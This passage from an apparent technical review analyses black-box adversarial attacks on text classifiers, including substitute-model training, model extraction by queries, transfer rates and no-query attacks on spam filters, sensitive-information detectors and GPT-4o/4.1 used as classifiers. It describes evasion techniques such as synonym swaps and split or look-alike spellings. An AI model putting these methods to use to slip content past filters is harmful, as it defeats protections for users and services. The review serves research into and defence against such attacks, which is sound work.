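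A more basic limit is that the GAN has no information about the target beyond the 100 labels. If a word appears in none of the labelled tweets, synthetic samples cannot show the attacker how the target treats it. They can still help by making a large network less likely to memorise quirks of a few tweets, but this benefit should run out quickly, and the table is consistent with that. The attacker could collect tweets for free and lacked only labels, but the GAN was trained only on labelled tweets. A pretrained substitute would have used unlabelled text.

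The comparison with 3,000 real tweets is also less impressive than it looks. The 27.40% is the lowest of five results on the test tweets, so it probably includes some luck, and the substitute trained on 3,000 tweets was only a modestly accurate copy of the target. An attacker would also need labelled tweets to choose how many synthetic samples to add. Shi and colleagues had 500 for testing, most of which an attacker could have used for training instead. In the earlier experiment, substitutes trained on 324 real tweets disagreed with the target on 28 to 31 of 100 tweets, about as many as the substitutes trained with the GAN's help. By that rough comparison, the GAN saved a little over 200 queries.

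### Choosing texts instead of altering them

Shi and colleagues' evasion attack uses the substitute to select existing texts, not to alter them. It picks texts that the substitute scores close to the threshold between the two classes, where the target is more likely to misclassify them. For example, an attacker who wants subjective texts that the target will classify as objective looks among those that the substitute only just classifies as objective.

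They report no success rate for this attack because they did not have the correct labels. Human readers could have labeled a few hundred tweets, though they might have found many of the selected tweets hard to classify. In that case, the target's answers would be debatable but not clearly wrong. The method would be of limited use to a spammer in any case, since a spammer can only choose among texts that deliver a particular message.

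Shi and colleagues give only one figure for an attack that uses the substitute, and it concerns poisoning. They took 1,000 texts and switched the labels of the 10% about which the substitute trained with 300 synthetic samples was most confident, half from each end of the scale. A classifier retrained with the altered labels disagreed with the original on 48% of the texts. They give no figure for a classifier retrained on the same texts with unaltered labels. Their substitute disagreed with the target on about a quarter of tweets even after training on 3,000 correctly copied labels, so some of the 48% may not be due to the switched labels. Outsiders also can't normally retrain an online service, and Shi and colleagues don't say which classifier they retrained instead.

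### Training a substitute without real texts

A GAN can also supply the queries. *A Data-Free Substitute Model Training Method for Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Chen and Shen, 2023) proposes DaST-T, a method for attackers who have no texts like the target's training data. Its generator produces random samples, the target labels them, and the substitute trains on the result. The attacker then runs an existing full-access attack on the substitute and sends the altered texts to the target. Training requires no real texts, though the attacker must still have a text to alter.

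The method builds on DaST, an attack on image classifiers that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, had introduced three years earlier. In their version of the GAN game, the substitute $\hat T$ takes the discriminator's place:

$$\max_G\min_{\hat T}\; d\big(T(G(z)),\,\hat T(G(z))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the substitute's output is from the target's. The substitute is trained to match the target $T$ on each generated image, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the two still differ. For stability, the generator minimises $e^{-d}$, which is 1 when the outputs match and approaches 0 as $d$ grows. The attacker can compute the gradient through the substitute, so needs only the target's answers.

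Without further guidance, the generator may produce a narrow range of images, and the target may put nearly all of them in one or two classes. The substitute would then learn nothing about the other classes. Zhou and colleagues gave the generator a separate branch for each class $n$ and added a label-control loss, which is low when an image from branch $n$ gets the label $n$. Ideally the label would come from the target, but that would require the target's gradients, so they used the substitute's label instead. Early in training, the substitute's labels are of little use. As the substitute improves, the branches cover the target's classes better, which gives the substitute better training data.

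DaST-T works with text instead of images and adds a data augmenter, which helps the generator explore the space of possible samples faster. Each sample requires a query, so a generator that keeps producing similar texts wastes queries. Chen and Shen report that DaST-T outperformed other black-box attacks on text classifiers with fewer queries.

DaST sends no queries while it makes adversarial images, but it sends millions beforehand to train its substitute model. When Zhou and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, training levelled off after about 2 million queries with score access and 20 million with label-only access. The adversarial images then misled the target up to 98.35% of the time. The paper's comparison with other attacks lists about 671 queries per image for a label-only attack that queries the target directly, and a dash for DaST. If the 20 million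 training queries are counted, DaST would use fewer queries than that attack only if an attacker wanted to alter more than about 30,000 images.

Making 20 million queries would take about 55 years at 1,000 calls a day and cost around $18,500 at the price Krishna and colleagues estimated for sentiment queries. Digits are also easy to imitate. On small colour photographs in ten classes, DaST's substitutes reached only 25.15% accuracy with score access and 20.35% with label-only access, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for images and don't carry over to DaST-T, but they suggest how much time and money it can take to learn a classifier's behaviour from nothing.

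### Does text need a generator?

The two uses of a GAN have opposite costs.

| | Shi and colleagues | Chen and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the generator | Word counts | Samples that the target can label |
| Source of the labels | The label given to the generator | The target |
| Real texts needed to train the substitute | 100, labelled by the target | None |
| Queries for synthetic samples | None | One for each sample labelled |
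| New information about the target from synthetic samples | None | Up to one label or set of scores per query |

An attacker with plenty of texts but a strict daily query limit is in the first situation. The second situation, in which the attacker can query freely but has nothing resembling the target's data, could arise with a classifier of internal company documents or medical notes. It is unusual for spam, film reviews or tweets, which anyone can collect.

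Even in the second situation, an attacker may not need a generator. Krishna and colleagues copied a sentiment classifier by querying it with strings of random words. With about 13,500 queries, their substitute reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the target. To show that a text generator is worth training, researchers would have to compare it with random words, using the same pretrained substitute and the same number of queries.

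Random inputs work less well on images than on text. Krishna and colleagues mention earlier studies in which deep networks put most noise images into a single class. Zhou and colleagues' label-control loss is meant to solve this problem. Random text still contains real words, and a sentiment classifier will score "dreadful" and "delightful" differently even in a meaningless string.

Samples on which the substitute and the target differ may also not be the best ones for a generator to look for. Krishna and colleagues found that nonsense queries made better training data when all five of their question-answering targets agreed on the answer than when they disagreed. The five differed only in their random starting points, so a disputed answer may be an accident of training and a poor guide to how the target treats ordinary text. A generator that looks for disagreement could collect such accidents.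 They may help an attacker somewhat, since adversarial texts exploit the target's peculiarities, but they make the substitute harder to train with few queries.

More recent work on images has moved away from generators trained from scratch. *DiMEx* (2026) identifies unstable training as DaST's main weakness and notes that a generator with random starting weights first sends pure noise. Its attack starts from a pretrained image generator, so the early queries already look like pictures. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) found that public images selected using verbal descriptions produced better copies of the target model than synthetic images did. Dai and colleagues had already done much the same for text by filtering Wikipedia sentences.

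The idea of generating difficult queries is still used against models that write text instead of classifying it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Lion, a method that trains a copy of a GPT-style model on 70,000 queries and keeps generating instructions that the copy handles poorly. Its query generator plays a role similar to DaST's, but Lion uses far fewer queries.

Attackers may also need neither the data nor the queries. *No Query, No Access* (2025) describes an attack that starts only from the texts the attacker wants to alter. It uses public pretrained models and clustering, which groups similar texts, to build a stand-in dataset, then trains substitutes on it. Training doesn't involve the target, so the attacker cannot measure how well the substitutes agree with it before the attack and has to rely entirely on transfer.

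## When does a text made against a substitute mislead the real classifier?

An attacker with a substitute model can edit a spam message until the substitute classifies it as legitimate, without sending anything to the target classifier. The message then gets past the target only if the target has the same weakness. The transfer rate measures how often this happens. For a target $T$, a substitute $\hat T$ and a set $X$ of texts, let $x'$ be the altered version of a text $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual definition is

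$$\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \hat T(x')\neq y\ \text{and}\ T(x')\neq y\}|}{|\{x\in X:\ \hat T(x')\neq y\}|}$$

The denominator is the number of altered texts that misled the substitute. Some researchers divide by the number of all texts in $X$ instead, and this can change which of two attacks scores higher. In an invented example, the target blocks all 200 spam messages. A cautious attack changes one word per message, and a bolder one changes up to five.

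| Attack | Misled the substitute | Also misled the target | Share of the substitute's errors | Share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 32 | 80% | 16% |
| Bolder | 160 | 80 | 50% | 40% |

A spammer with many interchangeable messages loses nothing by discarding the ones that fail on the substitute, so the first percentage matters more. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message cares about the second. Both percentages are too high if researchers include texts that the target misclassified before anyone altered them.

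### Which models share weaknesses?

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report the broadest measurements for text in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (a different Yuan from the 2017 survey). They trained 63 neural classifiers, made adversarial texts against each one and tested them on the others. The classifiers differed in architecture, number of layers, word embeddings and tokenisation. Tokenisation divided the text into whole words, single characters or, for BERT and its relatives, pieces of words.

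The tasks were sorting news stories by subject and film-review sentences by sentiment. For each model and task, Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts, then randomly picked 500 of the altered texts that had misled that model, so their rates use the first denominator. Both of their attacks replace words with dictionary synonyms. One is a greedy search that changes the most promising words first, and the other is a genetic algorithm that combines promising versions of a text over several generations.

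Some targets are easier to mislead than others, whatever the substitute. The baseline is therefore a twin of each target, trained with the same settings but a different random starting point. If 90% of the texts made against the twin mislead the target, but only 70% of those made against another model do, the other model's differences from the target lower the success rate by 20 percentage points. The table gives the average drop when the substitute differs from the target in a single respect.

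| What differs | News, greedy | News, genetic | Film reviews, greedy | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, with tokenisation first, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. With the genetic algorithm, even a mismatch in tokenisation lowered the rate by less than five points. This could mean that its texts transfer well to every classifier or that they hardly transfer at all, since the table shows only differences from the twin's rate.

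The next table gives the greedy attack's transfer rates on news, averaged over all models of each type. ELMo is a pretrained network that reads both words and characters. The word-based models here start with random embeddings.

| Substitute | Word-based target | Character-based target | ELMo target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Character-based | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
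| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT-type | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made against a BERT-type substitute mislead word-based targets about a third of the time, but texts made against word-based substitutes mislead BERT-type targets only half as often. Yuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of words each model relies on. Their simpler models often classify a text by a few keywords, so replacing one can be enough to mislead them, while BERT uses more of the text.

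BERT-type substitutes were the only type in the table that did well against BERT-type targets, so an attacker who doesn't know the target has a reason to choose one. Texts made against BERT averaged 35.7%, just above the 35.4% for all types together, although according to the paper's summary they transfer slightly worse than others. The summary also describes pretrained models as harder to mislead, even if only their embeddings were pretrained, but two of the three kinds of pretrained word embeddings made less than half a percentage point of difference compared with random ones.

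All these classifiers learned from the same texts with the same correct labels. The attacker in this experiment sends no queries but has the target's entire training set, which is rarely available to outsiders.

### Attacking several models at once

A text that misleads several different substitutes is more likely to exploit something they all learned from the data than a quirk of one model. Yuan and colleagues therefore also attacked ensembles, groups of models whose scores they averaged. Attacking all 63 at once would be slow, so they looked for a small group that covers the rest. If $M$ is the pool of models, $A$ the set of attacks and $r(s,t,a)$ the rate at which texts made against $s$ with attack $a$ mislead $t$, the quality of a group $E$ is

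$$f(E)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\ \max_{s\in E,\,s\neq t}\ \min_{a\in A}\ r(s,t,a)$$

For each possible target $t$, the formula finds the group member whose texts mislead $t$ most often, judged by whichever attack does worse, and then averages these rates over all targets. A second genetic algorithm searches for the best group by merging two good ones, drawing members from the merged set and occasionally swapping one for another model. The search uses only the rates between pairs of models, so it doesn't require attacking each candidate group.

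Texts made against the resulting ensembles transferred better than texts made against single models and, for some targets, better than texts made against the target's own twin. From these texts, Yuan and colleagues derived word-replacement rules that work without a substitute model. Three news stories altered by such rules misled all 63 models. In one, "cut" the budget became "contract" the budget, and in another "President Bush" became "Chairman Bush". A reader would still recognise the subject of both stories.

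### Texts made against a copy of the target

In the transfer attacks described earlier, the attacker trains the substitute on labels from the target, which should make the substitute behave more like the target. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this with BERT classifiers for four tasks in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* They queried each target with Amazon reviews or news articles from outside its training data, trained a second BERT model on the answers and attacked this copy. Their main attack uses the copy's gradients to find the most influential words and puts typos in them, such as "0h" for "oh". They measured transfer as the share of the attack texts that the target got wrong.

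Each table cell gives the copy's accuracy, then the transfer rate. The first two settings use as many queries as the target had training texts, and the third uses five times as many.

| Task (queries) | Target's accuracy | Copied from scores | Copied from labels only | Copied from scores, five times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews (22,142) | 85.5% | 85.3%, 48.6% | 84.6%, 40.2% | 85.8%, 47.3% |
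| Yelp reviews (520,000) | 95.6% | 94.1%, 35.5% | 93.7%, 21.6% | 95.0%, 43.3% |
| News subjects (112,000) | 94.5% | 90.5%, 47.5% | 90.0%, 33.0% | 92.3%, 53.6% |
| Blog topics (7,098) | 97.1% | 88.2%, 64.9% | 85.6%, 51.4% | 92.8%, 76.5% |

The queries for the blog classifier would have cost about $7 at Google's prices, and the resulting texts misled it almost two thirds of the time.

He and colleagues also made texts with DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, which use the copy's scores but not its gradients. On news, these texts transferred only 16.1% to 25.6% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the typos placed with gradients. They take this as confirmation that copying a model makes the original more vulnerable. But all four attacks ran on the copy, so the comparison measures the benefit of using its gradients, and perhaps of more damaging typos. To measure the benefit of copying, they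 would have needed to compare the copy with a BERT model trained on the task without the target's answers. Models trained without copying also share weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues found that synonyms chosen against one BERT-type model misled others 39.6% of the time on news.

### Does high agreement predict high transfer?

A substitute that gives the same labels as the target may also fail on the same adversarial texts. In three of the four tasks, more queries increased both the substitute's accuracy as a copy of the target and the transfer rate. On Trustpilot reviews, more queries barely changed either.

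Across tasks, by contrast, a copy closer to its target's accuracy can have a lower transfer rate. The first copy of the Yelp classifier came within 1.5 percentage points of its target's accuracy, but only 35.5% of its texts transferred. The blog copy fell 8.9 points short, and 64.9% of its texts transferred. An attacker therefore can't estimate the transfer rate from the copy's accuracy alone, though the tasks differ in too many other ways to conclude that poor copies are better.

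The type of model matters even when the task stays the same. He et al. copied two news classifiers, one based on the smaller version of BERT and one on the larger.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| Small | Small | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Large | Small | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Small | Large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

The four copies were almost equally accurate, but the best transfer rate was 22 points above the worst. Both mismatched pairs had lower transfer rates than either matched pair.

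The paper doesn't report how often each copy agrees with its target, but the reported accuracies set limits on this. If the small target is right on 94.5% of the test texts and its small copy on 90.5%, both must be right on at least 85.0% and they must differ on at least 4.0%, so they agree on between 85.0% and 96.0%. For the large copy of the same target, the limits are 85.2% and 96.2%. Because these ranges overlap, the large copy might have agreed with the target less often than the small copy did, which would explain part of the gap in transfer.

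The label-only results support the same conclusion. When the attacker saw only labels, the copies lost between 0.4 and 2.6 points of accuracy, but the transfer rates fell by 8 to 15 points. Krishna and colleagues had found that a copy imitates the target on ordinary texts almost as well without the scores, but losing them evidently makes it worse at imitating the target's weaknesses. Scores indicate how close each text is to another class, which an attacker needs to know to push a text across the boundary. Smoothing the scores to give the less likely classes more weight raised the transfer rate in all four tasks.

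Two models that agree on ordinary texts may not agree on adversarial ones, because adversarial edits separate features that usually occur together, and each model may rely on a different feature. If spam usually contains both "winner" and "free", a target filter that looks for "winner" and a substitute that looks for "free" will agree on nearly every message. An attacker who studies the substitute will remove "free", and the target will still block the message. A poor substitute may still be good enough if the edits would confuse almost any classifier. In the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues, even an inaccurate substitute produced images that usually misled the target.

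### Drawing many candidates from one substitute

If only some adversarial texts transfer, an attacker who can send a few queries may do better by making many versions of each text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used the substitute to learn a distribution of texts. For each text, the method fits a table $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry. Each row determines how likely each word or word piece is at that position. Drawing one entry independently from each row produces a new version of the text.

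To fit the table with gradients, the method uses a smooth blend of words at each position, much as Song and colleagues did in their search for triggers. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi,y)\big]+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is a blended text drawn according to $\Theta$. The loss $\ell$ reaches zero when the substitute prefers a wrong class by a fixed margin. The second term is high for texts that a language model finds improbable, and the third for texts whose meaning differs from the original. The two weights $\lambda$ control how much fluency and meaning count. Making one adversarial text in this way took about 20 seconds.

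The attacker then draws real texts from the table and sends them to the target until its label changes or 1,000 texts have failed. The attacker needs to see only the labels the target returns. Guo and colleagues used classifiers based on GPT-2 as substitutes and attacked 1,000 test texts per task.

| Target and task | Substitute's training texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries |
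|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news subjects | Same as the target's | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | Same as the target's | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 |
| BERT, film reviews | Same as the target's | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | Same as the target's | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 |
| BERT, film reviews | Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 11.1% | 138 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 97.3% | 26.1% | 319 |

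These figures are much more impressive than those of Yuan and colleagues, but they measure something different, because a text counts as a success if any of up to 1,000 versions misleads the target. Even if each version had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one success would be $1-0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%.

The query averages suggest that successful attacks usually need few attempts. On news, every version failed for 8.8% of the texts. If the average includes these failures, they account for 88 of the 107 queries, leaving about 21 for each of the other texts. In the other rows, too, the average is somewhat more than ten times the remaining accuracy in percent. An attacker who gave up after 100 attempts would probably lose few successes and save most of the queries.

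In the first four rows, the attacker has the target's training data, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In the last two, the attacker knows only the task. A substitute trained on Yelp reviews worked almost as well against the film-review classifier as one trained on film reviews. Against the Yelp classifier, a substitute trained on film reviews left accuracy at 26.1%, compared with 2.6% for one trained on Yelp reviews.

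Texts that transfer also tend to differ more from the original. The news texts that misled the GPT-2 substitute had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, where 1 means identical, but those that misled BERT averaged only 0.69. Lowering the weight on similarity made the texts transfer better. The risk is that an edit changes the correct label, so that the target's new answer is right. This may well have happened in an entailment example made with full access to the target, where the attack replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value" and removed the negation that made the sentence a contradiction. Human readers picked out the altered one of two texts 76.06% of the time, but they did not label the texts, so the test doesn't show whether the correct labels changed.

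### Attacks with no queries

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) addresses the no-query setting by training the substitute on a different dataset for the same task, and gives the attacker a single attempt. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on the SpamAssassin collection, the attacker trains the substitute on Enron emails. The substitute is GPT-2 with one extra layer of about 1,000 weights that maps the language model's internal state to a class, and only this layer needs training.

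The attack keeps the first half of the original text and lets GPT-2 rewrite the rest. Before each new word, it computes how the substitute's loss for the correct class depends on GPT-2's internal state, and shifts that state ten times in the direction that raises the loss. GPT-2 then predicts the next word from the shifted state. Its normal predictions also have a small influence, which should keep the text fluent. If $p$ gives the normal word probabilities and $\tilde p$ the shifted ones, the attack draws each word in proportion to

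$$p^{\,0.03}\,\tilde p^{\,0.97}$$

A weakness of the method is that the new second half may leave out whatever put the text in its class. In a test on sensitive company information, one original text described two people as belonging to "enrons office of the chairman", but the rewrite described them only as "part of the same enrons group". If their position was the sensitive part, the rewrite contains nothing sensitive for the classifier to detect.

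Na and colleagues asked four people to label 50 pairs of texts, each an original and its rewrite, from each of two collections. They correctly labelled 82% of the rewrites and 84% of the originals in the sensitive-information collection, and 94% and 97% in the spam collection. They rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning at about 3.8 out of 5. If the attack had succeeded on these pairs, most of the successful rewrites were adversarial in the full sense, because people still labelled them correctly.

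It is less clear how much the substitute contributes. In a test on toxic comments, giving the shifted probabilities more weight raised the success rate only slightly, while keeping less of the original text raised it more. Much of the effect may come from replacing half of the text with other text to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability.

*CT-GAT* (Lv, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses no substitute for the target's task. It starts from a public collection of adversarial texts, paired with their originals, that other attacks had produced against hate speech and sentiment classifiers. Those attacks used both word replacements and misspellings against three kinds of pretrained model. Lv and colleagues trained BART, a language model that rewrites texts, to turn each original into its adversarial version. The attacker can then apply the trained generator to other tasks, such as spam detection,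 without knowing anything about the target. Although the method's full name includes the words "generative adversarial", it isn't a GAN because it has no discriminator.

The published results still depend on queries, because the attacker sends the target one generated version after another until one misleads it. Na and colleagues reran the method with at most ten queries per text and compared it with a single attempt by Q-FAKER. All the targets in the table are BERT classifiers.

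| Test set | CT-GAT, original results (average queries) | CT-GAT, at most 10 queries | Q-FAKER, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 88.0% (19) | 4.1% | 54.6% |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 86.8% (27) | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 14.8% (59) | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Spam (Enron) | 4.2% (39) | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The fall from 88.0% to 4.1% is larger than one would expect if successes took only 19 queries on average. Na and colleagues were testing a competitor's method and may have used different settings from the original ones. Neither method is very effective against spam filters. The spam messages are about ten times as long as the texts with sensitive information, and the half that Q-FAKER keeps probably contains enough evidence for the filter to classify them correctly.

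Q-FAKER's texts also misled a convolutional network trained from scratch 23.5% of the time on SpamAssassin and 64.6% of the time on FAS. The attacker must still know the target's task and have labelled texts for it.

A generator trained on hate speech and reviews also worked on sensitive company information, which Lv and colleagues attribute to features that adversarial texts share across tasks. Results from their own variants suggest that misspellings account for much of this success. A generator trained only on word replacements succeeded on 53.0% of the EDENCE texts instead of 88.0%, and on 3.1% of the SpamAssassin messages instead of 14.8%. Many of the printed examples split words or use foreign letters that look like English ones, as in "tru e" or "en ron". Any classifier that relies on recognising whole words or common word pieces will have trouble with these, whatever its task.

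A more direct test of the idea gave mixed results. The word-level generator was trained on one hate speech dataset, then on three datasets of toxic language, then on those three plus three sentiment datasets. Adding the sentiment datasets raised the success rate on three toxicity classifiers by 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points, but it also enlarged the training set. On one of these classifiers, the generator trained only on hate speech had a success rate of 85.5%, compared with 46.8% when trained on three datasets and 52.0% when trained on six.

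They also compared which words most affect different models, by hiding each word in turn and recording how much the model's confidence fell. For BERT and RoBERTa, the top fifth of words overlapped by 0.508 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.125 for words chosen at random. This helps explain why transfer works between models trained for the same task. The overlap reported for RoBERTa and XLNet is exactly 1.000, which is hard to believe because it means that the same words ranked highest for two different models in every sentence.

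Human readers checked 40 pairs from each category and gave the successful texts their original label 83.5% of the time for toxic messages and 96.5% of the time for sensitive information.

### When the set of labels is not fixed

All these transfer rates assume that the target chooses one label from a known list. Some classifiers give a text several labels at once, and a large language model asked to classify may answer "happy" when the list contains only "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* describes TDOA, an attack for these cases. Its substitute predicts groups of similar texts and labels instead of individual labels. The attacker needs 50 texts labelled by the target, and a clustering program sorts them into three groups. Ideally, the groups correspond to broad categories such as positive and negative emotions.

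For each text, the attack finds the group whose average text is least similar to it. It then removes each word in turn and measures how much the substitute's probability for this distant group rises. Starting with the most influential word, it tries synonyms and keeps the one that raises this probability most. It stops when the substitute assigns the text to another group or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94. Aiming for the most distant group should move the text far from all its original labels, including those that the substitute placed in a neighbouring group.

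An attack that removes only some of a text's labels gets partial credit. If a text labelled "joy", "surprise" and "love" keeps only "joy", the attack counts as two thirds of a success. The paper used this score for three multi-label emotion classifiers, and ordinary success rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of OpenAI's language models. The attacker sends the target either the best candidate or the best five.

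| Target | Texts | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, several labels | Emotional tweets | 42.3% | 67.3% |
| BERT, several labels | Film reviews | 32.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | Emotional tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | Film reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Emotional tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Film reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% |

For the language models, an attack counts as a success if the new label differs from the one the model gave the original text. A change from "joy" to "happy" would therefore count, although the two labels mean nearly the same thing. A change from "very positive" to "positive" also counts, even though the edited review may really be milder. A language model may also give the same text two different labels. Sending the unaltered texts twice would show how often the label changes without any edit. The paper measures similarity with embeddings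 instead of asking readers for labels, so we can't tell how many of the altered texts are adversarial in the sense used here.

TDOA became much weaker when the researchers replaced its clustered substitute with other models trained on the same emotion data, or used Anthropic's Claude as a substitute for the GPT models. It lost 26 percentage points against the multi-label classifiers and 23 against the language models. This seems to contradict the idea that a substitute more similar to its target gives better transfer. But the attack also needs a distant group to aim for, and it ranks words by probabilities that services like Claude may not supply, so similarity may not be the only thing that changed. The texts made against the more similar substitutes also stayed slightly closer to the originals. With more groups, the attack succeeded more often and the texts became less similar to the originals,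 so part of TDOA's advantage probably comes from making larger changes.

The substitute may also be poorly trained. With 50 texts, batches of 32 and three passes, it is updated only six times. Unless it starts from a pretrained model, it could learn very little, and the synonyms it picks might be little better than random ones. Random synonyms with the same limit on similarity would have been a useful control. The paper also appears unfinished, since its introduction still has "XX" in place of one of the success rates.

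TDOA is not quite a no-query attack, because the attacker first needs the target's labels for the 50 texts. Those texts come from the same collection as the texts under attack, so the attacker must also have similar texts, but doesn't need their correct labels.

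## How much did each attack need to know?

The papers that introduced the seven attacks in the table below call six of them some form of "black-box" attack, but those six assume different levels of access. One attacker never queries the target classifier before the attack, while another sees the classifier's scores and has the emails it was trained on. All seven attackers know the target's task.

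| Attack | Access to the target | Queries in training | Queries per text | Auxiliary texts | Knowledge of labels | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Dua and Singh | Labels | None | 1,200 to 2,600 (calculated) | Unlabelled sentences from the collection under attack | None needed | "Black-box" |
| Wong | Scores | 1,700 to 6,900 (calculated) | None | 26,972 emails that the target trained on, and 1,717 spam messages from the same collection | Two classes, and which messages are spam | "Largely black-box" |
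| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | Scores | About 45,000 for one pass (calculated) | None | Reviews from the target's corpus that it did not train on, and paraphrase pairs | All classes, and each text's correct label | "Black-box" |
| Ren and colleagues | Full, while training | Gradients at every step | None | The target's own training texts | All classes, and each text's correct label | "White-box" |
| Shi and colleagues | Labels | 600 with the GAN, 6,000 without | None | Tweets that the attacker collected | Two classes | "Black-box" |
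| Guo and colleagues | Labels | None | 43 to 319 on average | The target's own training texts, or texts from another collection | All classes, and each text's correct label | "Black-box" |
| Na and colleagues | None | None | None | Texts from another collection | All classes, and each text's correct label | "Hard black-box" |

Neither Wong nor Vijayaraghavan and Roy give a total number of queries, but their settings allow an estimate. If Wong's generator wrote one rewrite per message, each pass took 1,717 queries, one for each spam message, and every run collapsed within four passes. Wong also ranked all the messages by the filter's confidence to pick the easier ones for the second experiment, which took another 1,717 queries.

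Vijayaraghavan and Roy gave 60% of their corpus to the target, 30% to the attacker and 10% to the final test. The attacker's share of 50,000 film reviews is therefore 15,000, but this figure is approximate because the paper also lists 25,000 training reviews for the target, which is half the corpus, not 60%. Training the substitute layer takes one query per review, and each pass of reinforcement learning takes two because it compares two rewrites.

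The attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about labels. Zhao, Dua and Singh's attack only checks whether the target's answer changes, so it needs no correct labels. Wong's attacker needs a supply of spam and can treat "not spam" as the wrong answer, but this works only with two classes. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward works with any number of classes, but the attacker has to know the correct label of every training text.

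Published software can reduce what an attacker has to collect. OpenAttack, a public toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, includes a version of Zhao, Dua and Singh's method with GANs already trained on SNLI, the entailment corpus, or SST, a collection of film-review sentences. The SNLI version tries ten samples in each of up to six rounds, so it makes at most 60 queries. The default SST version passes the text through the autoencoder once, with some noise, and sends the result to the target without any search. A programmer left the comment "Something maybe wrong here" at this point in the code. A low success rate for the default version would therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

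### What do "black-box" and "grey-box" mean?

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) pointed out that researchers used "black box" inconsistently, and asked them to state how much access they allowed. Definitions have not become much more precise since. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines a black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the details of the system but may ask it to label inputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. *Divided We Fall* (2025) describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model and can only send inputs and receive outputs. Neither definition specifies which texts the attacker has, and the second doesn't specify whether an output is a label or a score.

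Wong's attack needed the filter's scores as well as its labels. The filter still classified nearly all the rewrites shown in the paper as spam, so an attacker who saw only labels would have received the same answer almost every time, and the generator would have learned nothing about how to mislead the filter. Wong suggested training against a known model instead and relying on the attack to transfer to the real filter, but did not test this.

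Na and colleagues' term "hard black-box" adds to the confusion because it refers to an attacker who cannot query the target, whereas "hard-label" elsewhere means the attacker can query it and see the chosen class.

"Grey-box" is used even less consistently. Vijayaraghavan and Roy noted in 2019 that earlier papers defined it in quite different ways, and later surveys still do. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses it for transfer attacks, in which the attacker may never have contacted the target. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it for attacks in which the attacker may know the training data, the architecture and the parameters, but not the defence that protects the model. If the classifier has no defence, this attacker has full access. Ren and colleagues call their own attack white-box, but it is grey-box under Xu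 and colleagues' definition.

A list of what the attacker knows is more informative than any of these names. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write full knowledge as

$$\theta=(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{X},f,w)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the learned parameters. They count attackers with part of this knowledge as grey-box. Black-box attackers have no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data, though they may query the system for labels or scores. On this scheme Wong's attack is grey-box, because the attacker has both $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{X}$. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables of data, even lists the distribution of the training data as part of white-box knowledge. By that standard, an attacker with other reviews from the target's corpus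 already has some of the knowledge that "black-box" is supposed to rule out.

### When attacker and target share a corpus

Wong trained both the target and the judge on the same 13,236 legitimate emails and 13,736 spam messages, and the generator started as a copy of the judge. Even the spam messages that none of the three had been trained on came from the same collection.

The three models also shared a vocabulary, which Wong built from the 3,000 most frequent words in each class of training emails, so the generator could write only words that the filter had a weight for. A spammer outside the experiment would not know this list and would waste attempts on words the filter treats as unknown.

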